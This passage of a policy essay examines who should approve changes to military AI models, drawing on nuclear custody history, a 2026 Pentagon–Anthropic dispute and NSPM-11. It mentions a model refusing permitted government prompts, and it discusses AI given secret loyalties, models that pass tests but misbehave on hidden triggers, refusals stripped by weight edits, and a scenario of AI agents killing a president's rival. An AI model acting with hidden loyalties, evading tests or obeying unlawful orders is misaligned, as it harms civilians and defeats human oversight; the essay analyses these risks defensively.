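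Locks restored some of the physical control that custody had provided. After touring nuclear sites in Europe in late 1960, a congressional subcommittee recommended fitting all American nuclear weapons in European NATO countries with permissive action links, which prevent crews from arming a weapon without a code. In July 1961 a State Department lawyer summarised a Pentagon paper on such devices, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. According to the paper, a mechanical lock could prevent unauthorised use, but an electronic version was still years away.

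The subcommittee also criticised the Defense Department for withholding information from Congress. NATO's supreme commander in Europe had put complete American weapons on allied aircraft, ready for quick launch, and Congress's atomic energy committee had not heard about it promptly. The department had previously assured Congress that warheads would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them.

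Officials disagreed about whether the transfers had weakened civilian control. Congressman Chet Holifield, who led the subcommittee, spoke of its "erosion" under steady military pressure. Roswell Gilpatrick, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, denied in 1961 that moving weapons from the commission to the Defense Department weakened it. A civilian led the department, and only the President could authorise the transfers. Gilpatrick's argument is convincing if civilian control means the right to decide. The locks mattered because that right does not physically stop an officer who disobeys.

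Civilian custody gave a new president time to review a plan to deploy more nuclear weapons. Eisenhower approved the plan, which would send more weapons to military bases, four days before leaving office in January 1961. The commission's acting chairman delayed it so that President John F. Kennedy could review it. In May Kennedy approved the plan but excluded additional weapons for allied forces. The Joint Chiefs protested the delay, and the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) records concern about its effect on war plans. An independent office that controlled the release of retrained models could likewise hold a doubtful one until an elected leader had considered it.

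### Two keys for the Thor missiles

The United States agreed in February 1958 to supply Britain with Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the two governments shared control of 60 missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, and American officers had charge of the warheads. The agreement made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments".

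Each government sent its orders down its own chain of command. A British order would go from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command to the squadrons, and an American order would go through Strategic Air Command and its air division in Britain. The crew would check the equipment, raise the missile, fuel it and switch it to internal power. Once authenticated orders had arrived, a British officer and an American officer would turn their keys. The sequence took about 15 minutes.

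The British key started the launch and the American key armed the warhead, so neither government could launch an armed missile without the other. But military officers held both keys, so the arrangement protected civilian leaders against their own officers only to the extent that those officers waited for orders.

The two governments first planned to store the warheads separately from the missiles. But preparing the missiles would have taken 57 hours with warheads from a central store at Lakenheath, or 24 hours with warheads from the main Thor bases. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. It was therefore decided in May 1960 to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut the preparation time to 15 minutes.

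Fitting the warheads raised doubts about whether the United States still had custody of them, as American law required. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, pointed out in a letter that month that if holding one key amounted to exclusive custody, Britain could claim exclusive custody too. The Defense Department accepted that two keys meant joint control of the missile, but maintained that the American officer still fully possessed the warhead because the officer could prevent the launch.

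The keys also had practical weaknesses. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to look for flaws. The Thors never had permissive action links. Twigge and Scott think British crews might have been able to arm the missiles alone in a crisis, but consider it virtually inconceivable that the single American at a launch could have overridden the British veto.

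### What the keys did not control

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 exposed a gap in the dual-key system. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the head of the Royal Air Force that he did not want Bomber Command alerted, but that it should be ready to act if necessary. Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, who led Bomber Command, then raised its alert level and brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness. He apparently did not consult the American authorities, and available records do not show that senior leaders in Washington knew about the alert.

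Cross's post allowed him to order that level of alert, and Twigge and Scott found no evidence that he exceeded his powers. The keys required both governments to agree to a launch, but one commander could bring almost the whole force closer to launching. The hypothetical drones could have a similar gap if approvers controlled the model's weights but a commander could change the firing threshold in a separate settings file. The commander could then make the fleet more aggressive without retraining the model.

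A digital version of the two keys could cover both the model's weights and its settings. The drones' computers would load a new model only if two separate institutions had signed it electronically, and any later change to the weights or settings would invalidate the signatures. This would prevent one office from installing an unapproved version, but it would not show whether the approved version was safe.

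### The annual stockpile assessment

Congress requires the heads of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and the commander of US Strategic Command to assess the country's nuclear weapons every year. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) moved this requirement from section 2525 of title 50 of the US Code to section 6117 of title 10.

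The current text, the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, covers safety, reliability, performance and military effectiveness. Each official judges only the qualities for which they are directly responsible. The process has four steps:

1. Each laboratory head appoints a "red team", which must include experts from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the laboratory's assessment.
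2. By 1 December, the four officials submit separate reports. They state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test and identify anything that made it harder for them to reach an accurate judgement. The commander also discusses which other weapons or measures could do the job if one type proves deficient.
3. By 1 February, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy send every report to the President "without change". They can add comments, separately or together, and their own conclusions about the stockpile.
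4. By 15 March, the President forwards the material to Congress. If the President does not, the four officials must brief the congressional defence committees by 30 March.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* likewise says that the Secretaries pass on the assessments unaltered.

None of the four officials has a veto. A laboratory head who loses confidence in a warhead cannot withdraw it from service, and a commander who wants to keep it cannot stop the laboratory head from reporting those doubts. The President receives both opinions and decides what to do, which avoids the danger that a military officer's refusal will block an elected leader's policy.

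### Why separate reports differ from a shared signature

People who must all sign one document have to agree on its wording. Suppose testers never tried the retrained drones in dust storms, and the commander expects dust on one day in three. Under pressure to finish, the group might agree to call the drones "acceptable with appropriate monitoring". A minister who read that would not know that anyone had been worried. If the testers and the commander reported separately, the minister would learn about the gap in testing from one report and the likely weather from the other, and could ask for more tests.

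The rule against changing the reports matters because each one passes through officials who may dislike it. A Secretary who disagrees with a laboratory has to say so in a separate comment, so the President can compare the two views. After a failure, investigators could also see who had given a warning and who had dismissed it.

The rule protects a report only after an official has submitted it, so an official who fears dismissal can write a milder one. The red teams have less protection than the four officials, because they report to the laboratory head whose work they challenge. The laboratory head then summarises their findings for the Secretaries, so a strong objection could reach the President in a weaker form. The official in charge of US nuclear security may also set up a team from a rival design laboratory to carry out independent calculations and experiments, but the law does not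 require this.

The reports are all classified, so the public cannot judge how frank they are. There is also no public evidence on how often the officials disagree, or whether their separate reports have revealed faults that a joint report would have hidden. The case for separate reports therefore rests on how they handle disagreement.

### Applying the stockpile model to retraining

For a major change to the drones, an independent test organisation would report on the new model's behaviour, a military lawyer on the intended firing rule and the treatment of protected people, and the regional commander on the military need. The civilian official would receive the three reports unaltered, add a written decision and send everything to the legislature's defence committee. This would let the testers report their findings directly, which they could not do if only the official, the lawyer and the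 commander took part.

If the commander opposed a change that made the drones more cautious, the official could still approve it and explain why. The lawyer could keep the narrow veto on unlawful changes. Separate reports would therefore replace most of the vetoes in a joint approval rule. This would reduce the problem with unanimous panels, which block many sound changes because each member adds another chance of refusal.

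The yearly timetable would not suit a model that engineers retrain every week. They would have replaced the model about nine times by the time a report written on 1 December reached the President on 1 February, and about 15 times by the time it reached Congress in mid-March. If three people instead reported on every version, they would write 156 reports a year for one fleet, and would probably start copying from the previous week's reports.

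The stockpile assessors also have an easier comparison to make, because they mostly check whether existing designs still work as intended, whereas retraining a model can deliberately change what counts as correct behaviour. A president can personally decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but no minister can consider every shot by several hundred drones, so civilian leaders have to exercise most of their control before the model enters service.

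Physical custody would also be harder to maintain over a model than over a warhead. A guard can keep a warhead in a vault, but anyone who copies a model's weights has a working model even if the original stays locked away, so the drones themselves would have to reject unsigned versions.

The annual limits on nuclear deployments offer a better way to handle weekly updates. A minister could approve one version of the drones' model after reading the full set of reports, and set limits on how far later versions may depart from it. For example, a new version might be allowed to attack, per 1,000 ambiguous scenes, at most 20 trucks that the approved version would have spared, of which at most four could be civilian. It would also have to pass every test of whether it obeys an order to abort.

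An update that enabled the drones to recognise tanks covered in tyres would probably stay within these limits and could go ahead after standard tests. In the earlier example, the new model attacked 220 trucks that the old one had not attacked. That is 11 times the first limit, so the update would need a new decision from the minister. As under the Pentagon's directive, engineers would have to compare each version with the approved one, not the previous week's.

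Testers would need to allow for chance, because a model whose true rate was exactly 20 per 1,000 would score above 20 in a little under half of all 1,000-scene tests. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 20, they could find at most 12 such trucks in the sample. A commander who needed a larger change quickly could ask for a temporary increase in the limit, much as the Secretary of Defense could exceed some deployment limits by 10%. The civilian official should set the size of the increase in advance and receive a report each time a commander uses it.

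## The 2026 dispute over who may change the military's AI models

The government can limit how far a model departs from its approved version only if it controls which version its forces run. Private companies train many of the language models the US military uses, so they shape how a new version behaves before any official sees it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how much say a supplier should have. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on the Pentagon's response. A presidential memorandum now requires the government's approval before a company materially changes an AI system that US forces depend on, but it does not specify which official gives that approval.

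### Two limits in a contract

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection, which gave the company very different amounts of control over military use:

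| Layer | Purpose | On military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes how the model responds, including what it refuses | Anthropic trained each version before delivery |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity | Recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and could not intervene |
| Usage policy | Lists uses that the customer agrees to avoid | Bound the customer by contract, but Anthropic could not enforce it technically |

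The dispute was mainly about the usage policy. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The second prohibition would presumably rule out using Claude to run weapons like the hypothetical drones.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

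The two limits were contract terms, so deleting them would not have changed Claude's disposition. A model can refuse a task that its contract permits or carry out one that the contract forbids. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A defence ministry that wants a model to perform every lawful task therefore has to negotiate over training as well as permitted uses.

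### Each side's reasons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He told the Pentagon that these proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not from a wish to second-guess its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

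Approvers need that sort of knowledge from the engineers who build a model. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values, and test results could not settle a disagreement about those, even if tests showed that Claude had become accurate enough to control a weapon.

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control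 over lawful military uses of a critical system.

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

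If Michael's account is right, an urgent decision in battle could have depended on someone at a company answering the phone. That is a strong objection to letting a supplier veto individual uses, but a much weaker one to a rule on retraining, because approvers would decide before the new model entered service. The objection that nobody elected the company applies equally to both.

Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause ...". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the episode to the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon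 acted against the company, Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

### The designation

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

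Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and that week the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying the two sides were "very close here".

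The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Chief Information Officer jointly recommended the designation, and Hegseth signed it. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a four-page memorandum by Michael contained the government's entire rationale. The three officials added little independent scrutiny if they all relied on this memorandum, because Michael had been negotiating with the company himself.

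Michael's post also matters for retraining because the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is one of the three approvers in the first stage of the Pentagon's senior review, and would become the sole approver under the Coons–Reed bill. The same official could then negotiate with a supplier over its model, judge whether the supplier is a security risk, and approve the weapon that uses the model.

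### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | District court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law about an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | A 2018 law about "any person" who may sabotage or manipulate one |
| Ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation by 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |
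| View of the evidence | The government had no clear basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

In California, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the measures provisionally, holding in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that they were probably unlawful. In the final ruling, Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had also denied the company a fair process. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose any AI supplier.

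The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover a supplier with good intentions, writing that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop subversion and deception, and that a contractor who openly enforces agreed restrictions does neither.

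CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could turn a defence against espionage into a way to coerce contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. The risk matters for retraining because an engineer may hesitate to call a requested change unsafe if the objection could lose the company all its defence work.

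Both rulings stood in the autumn. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's ruling remained in effect, but it could not lift the separate designation under the 2018 law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

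### What a supplier can change

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The evidence in the California case contradicted this. Once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the model does not change on its own. To change its behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model to replace it.

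The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the department approves it for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these tests.

Anthropic had told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority focused on the next version of Claude, replying that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon can reject a version it dislikes, but its forces fall behind if it keeps the old one for long.

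These findings describe a limited form of joint approval. The company decides what to offer and the Pentagon decides whether to install it, so either can stop a change, but only the company can write a new version. The Pentagon is therefore like a minister who is given a single retraining plan to sign, which fails the test that civilians should set the options as well as choose among them. It could gain more control by specifying the behaviour it wants, asking for several versions to compare, or getting the right to retrain the model itself.

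According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the government's lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Experiments on retraining give this argument some support, since models can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a question resembles a bad part of their training data.

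But this difficulty applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so trust in the company was the only difference. If the Pentagon cannot detect an unwanted disposition by testing, replacing a supplier it distrusts with one it trusts removes only the danger of deliberate sabotage, because an honest supplier can still deliver a model with an unintended fault.

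### Other suppliers

OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that The Information published. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the department announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. The fact sheet does not name the companies or give the terms. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" wording in all such contracts, but it does not settle who may change a model's training.

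With several suppliers, the Pentagon relies less on any one company, because it can turn to another if one refuses. But switching suppliers can change the AI's behaviour as much as retraining does. Suppose headquarters officers use a language model that declines to rank 20 of every 100 doubtful targets, and an official replaces it with a rival's model that declines only two. Officers would then receive rankings for 18 more of every 100 doubtful targets, even though nobody had retrained a model. A joint approval rule should therefore cover replacing a model as well as retraining one.

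### What NSPM-11 says about changing a model

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy it from several suppliers. It also tells them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade, prevent the use of, or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system on which US personnel depend.

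The clause applies to companies and adversaries, but not to the government's own staff. A company would need approval to retrain the hypothetical drones to hold fire in 10% of ambiguous scenes instead of 30%. If air force engineers made the same change, the memorandum would require testing but not approval, even though the change would affect civilians in the same way.

The memorandum defines eleven terms but does not define "material modification". Suppose a supplier sends a new version that recognises more types of truck but, as a side effect, holds fire in only 25% of ambiguous scenes. The supplier might in good faith call this a routine improvement, but in 1,000 such scenes the fleet would engage at least 50 times when the approved version would have held fire. Unless the contract specifies how large a change in behaviour is material, the supplier's engineers will in practice decide which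 changes the government hears about.

It is also unclear whether approval must come before a change is made. The White House fact sheet says that nobody may disable, degrade or modify such a system "without prior approval". The corresponding clause of the memorandum omits the word "prior", so it could be read as allowing approval afterwards. For a weapon, only advance approval is of much use, since a later refusal cannot undo strikes the new version has already carried out.

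All AI that these agencies adopt must also be "steerable". The memorandum defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Retraining is one of the main ways to do this. The definition therefore makes the power to change a model's disposition a basic requirement, but does not specify whose objectives the system should pursue. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, describes the standard as steerable "to the commander's intent". Vinh Nguyen's reading is sensible for a tactical weapon, but the text could equally mean the objectives of the President, the Secretary of Defense or an agency head.

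A model that is easy to steer is also easier to misuse. A model may count as highly steerable if a few hours of retraining can remove its refusal to attack surrendering soldiers. The memorandum also requires systems to operate lawfully, which should rule out that change, but someone has to check that each new version still complies.

### An approval without a named approver

NSPM-11 requires the approval of the "Federal Government" but does not name an official, so several people could claim the authority to approve a change to the drones' AI. A contracting officer, who can sign and amend the supplier's contract, could accept a new version as a delivery. A programme manager could approve it after testing, or a regional commander could approve it because the drones fly in that region. An under secretary could claim the decision by arguing that a lower firing threshold is a matter of policy.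 All four are part of the government, so approval by any one of them would arguably satisfy the clause, even if the other three objected or did not know about the change.

The memorandum's passage on accountability does not close this gap. It makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations" are met. In context, the obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, not deciding how readily a weapon should fire.

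The definition of the chain of command also does not specify who should approve a software change. It describes a succession of individuals through whom authority, direction and control pass, which includes the President, the Secretary and the commander of the drone unit. Military lawyers normally advise people in the chain, so they would have no vote unless another rule gave them one.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, but must personally report it in writing to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not make a named official similarly accountable for changes to how a weapon behaves.

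Later documents were supposed to supply much of the detail. The memorandum set deadlines of 90 or 120 days, which fell in early September and early October 2026:

| Document | Due | How it could settle who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Revised directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | By naming the approver for retrained weapons |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | By covering software that is not a weapon, such as target-ranking tools |
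| Classified annex | 3 September | By assigning approval for secret systems |
| Updated procurement processes | 3 October | By requiring each contract to name the official who accepts new versions |
| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | By specifying the evidence an approver must see |

None of the instructions for these documents requires the drafters to name an approver. The revised directive was still pending in early December. Even if issued, it would be unlikely to settle who approves changes to headquarters software, which the current version does not treat as an autonomous weapon. If only the classified annex named an approver, the public would not know who it was, and a supplier that needed to know whose approval to wait for might not either.

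### One accountable chain

Michael Horowitz, a former director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, supports the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability. In the article with Nguyen, he describes a chain that runs from the American people through the President to the troops, with commanders responsible for using AI appropriately. Experts from both parties have argued for this for years, and he thinks the policy largely continues the Biden-era memorandum it replaced.

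Applied to retraining, this argument favours giving the decision to one identifiable person. If the drones destroy an ambulance after an update, investigators would know who had accepted the risk, and voters could hold that person's superiors responsible. A supplier fits badly into this chain of responsibility because voters cannot dismiss its executives, and the President can give them orders only where a law or contract allows it. However, Horowitz does not say that only one person should review a change. Lawyers and testers could report to an accountable official without weakening the chain.

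A separate argument against joint approval is that it could take too long. If an enemy disguises its tanks and engineers have hours to respond, a commander cannot wait for a company, a lawyer and an under secretary to agree. NSPM-11 calls for advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay" and blames earlier administrations for undue bureaucracy. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the possible financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict".

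That argument is convincing for urgent recognition updates, but less so for changes in the acceptable risk to civilians, which officials can limit in advance. Contract disputes can also cause long delays. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails for three months without reaching an agreement, and the Pentagon allowed another six months to remove Claude. A contract that named an approver and defined a material change could save much more time than eliminating a reviewer.

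Horowitz also identifies the main weakness of relying on a single chain, which is that accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks. Horowitz doubts that everyone will trust the Trump administration to do so. A President may decline to discipline an official who approved a dangerous change, particularly if the President wanted it. Horowitz therefore thinks Congress should keep watching closely how national security agencies use AI.

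### Checks from outside the chain

Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the dispute left open who has the authority to set limits on military use: the company, the executive branch through its own reading of "lawful", the courts or Congress. Nguyen would give that authority to Congress, and wants the next defence and intelligence bills to include the revised weapons rules, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for independent evaluation. Two existing Senate proposals would put some rules on autonomous weapons into law.

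The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the case before it. Stanciuc reports that the majority left the President and the Secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". The two positions are largely compatible, because Congress can set the limits within which a President and Secretary strike that balance, and courts can enforce those limits.

Congress is much better suited to setting limits than to approving models. It could bar agencies from fielding a retrained weapon until independent testers have compared it with the approved version. It could also require a named civilian to sign any change that increases expected harm to civilians. But it could not examine monthly updates to hundreds of systems, and members would find it hard to debate classified test results in public.

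The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is more critical of the memorandum. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden memorandum, whose accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. Under the new memorandum, agencies must respect constitutional rights but get little guidance on how to do so.

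EPIC's main concern is privacy and civil rights, but its criticism also applies to weapons. A list of prohibited uses gives an approver a standard that does not depend on who holds office. Without one, a single accountable official must decide case by case what is acceptable, under pressure from the people who want the change. Horowitz's finding of continuity and EPIC's complaint can both be right, because the two memoranda may share the principle of human accountability but differ in how many specific rules they attach to it.

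A supplier can also act as an outside check, though an unreliable one. Its engineers may be the first to notice that a requested change makes the drones fire on ambulances, and it can refuse to do the work. But the company has commercial interests, may not see how forces use its model, and can lose its influence as soon as a rival offers to take over. Anthropic's two limits no longer restrained the Pentagon once it turned to other suppliers.

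Treating the supplier as an adviser with a duty to disclose would be more useful. For each new version, the company would report what it changed, which tests went badly and what it did not know. The government would attach this report unaltered to the approval file. The company could refuse to retrain a model if it considered the retraining unsafe, but could not stop the government from giving the work to someone else. The contract would need to protect a company that gave an unwelcome warning, because under the D.C. Circuit's reading good intentions are no defence against a supply-chain designation.

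Legislation could also remove one cause of such disputes. Anthropic insisted on its surveillance limit partly because it believed existing law had not caught up with AI. If Congress had already said which forms of AI surveillance were lawful, the company and the Pentagon would have had less to settle by contract.

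## Civilian control and the danger of armed forces loyal to one faction

Whoever can retrain a military model can also change whose orders it follows. Several researchers fear that a leader could use this power to build a force loyal to one person or party instead of the state. Joint approval could guard against this, because the leader would need other people's consent. But it could also let an officer obstruct an elected government, and it may fail if the leader can dismiss everyone whose consent is required.

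### How human soldiers get in the way

A leader who tries to seize power illegally normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn the intended victims. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special warfare command later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag people out of the chamber and that he had not carried it out. Lawmakers voted that night to lift martial law.

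Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup.
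- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons development.

Control over retraining would help against the first two dangers but do little about the third, which concerns access to AI.

Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 soldiers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is about 0.6%. Real soldiers influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher. But 100 drones with identical weights will usually all obey or all refuse the same order, so plotters who are 95% sure that one drone will obey can be almost as sure that all 100 will.

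Plotters who control a copy of the model can also try their order in a simulation, retrain the model if it refuses, and try again, without the risk of exposure that comes with sounding out a colonel. Engineers have already removed most refusals from one military language model by altering its weights, although their aim was to help soldiers with legitimate questions.

Giving every machine identical model weights can also make a force safer. Human soldiers have taken part in many coups, but if engineers had reliably trained the model to refuse to join one, every machine in the fleet would refuse. The danger depends too on how many people the machines replace. A few hundred drones could kill a president's opponents, but they could not run a country, and people would still have to arm and repair them.

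### Training machines to refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that governments use AI agents that are loyal to the person instructing them but refuse to break the law for that person. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which treat legal penalties only as a possible harm to their boss.

*Law-Following AI* describes a scenario set in 2032 in which a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse such an order and could go to prison for obeying it, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent. The paper adds that an agent's operators may be able to erase its memory, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

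The proposal would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a company's ethical values as the main limit on the agents' obedience, because elected legislatures make laws and courts have procedures for settling disputes about them. Relying on law avoids part of the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic, that nobody had elected the company.

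In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) are most insistent about the coercive powers a government uses at home, such as surveillance, policing and prisons. For the hypothetical drones, the proposal would therefore matter most if the government flew them over its own cities.

Testing whether an AI agent obeys the law is difficult. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent behaves as lawfully when nobody is watching as it does when observed, or that a secret phrase would not switch off its limits. The retraining experiments make this worry more concrete, since some models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a question resembled their training data.

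Someone also has to decide what the law requires. Suppose two candidates claim to have won the same election. Government lawyers write an opinion classifying the crowd outside parliament as insurgents, and engineers retrain the drones to treat it as a lawful target. The government could describe the change as a routine legal update. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether requiring law-following AI would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it would not, but note the Supreme Court's sympathy for broad claims of presidential power.

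### Who the proposals would involve

The Forethought report's main recommendations would divide control among several institutions. Governments should buy military AI from more than one provider and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Government AI should not serve partisan interests. Developers should let several independent groups test their models, audit them for secret loyalties, and maintain security that even their senior executives cannot bypass. Both the legislature and the executive should have staff with the technical knowledge to oversee the most advanced AI projects.

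*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, suggests that Congress could require the government to prove, using a specified test, that an AI agent follows the law before deploying it. Congress could impose this condition because the government needs its funding to buy and run AI agents. The paper also suggests that Congress could make official acts by an untested agent legally void. This could cancel an unlawful tax demand, but it could not undo a missile strike.

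These recommendations focus on who builds, tests and commands the machines, and much less on which officials approve each new version. Joint approval could fill that gap, but the approvers would need evidence that a fleet did not favour one party, which tests on pickup trucks would not provide.

Testers could give the fleet and its headquarters software the same illegal order many times, changing only who sent it or whom it targeted. If the system refused 99 of 100 orders to fire on a march by the government's supporters, but only 60 of 100 to fire on a march by the opposition, its training would almost certainly have given it a political bias. This test could miss a secret trigger, so auditors would also need to examine the training data and code, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

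### Two theories of civilian control

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished two ways for civilians to control an army. Under "objective" control, civilians set the goals and give professional officers considerable autonomy in military matters, while the officers stay out of politics and serve whichever government is legitimate. Under "subjective" control, one civilian group keeps the military obedient by tying it to that group's interests. Training drones to serve a political party would be an extreme form of subjective control.

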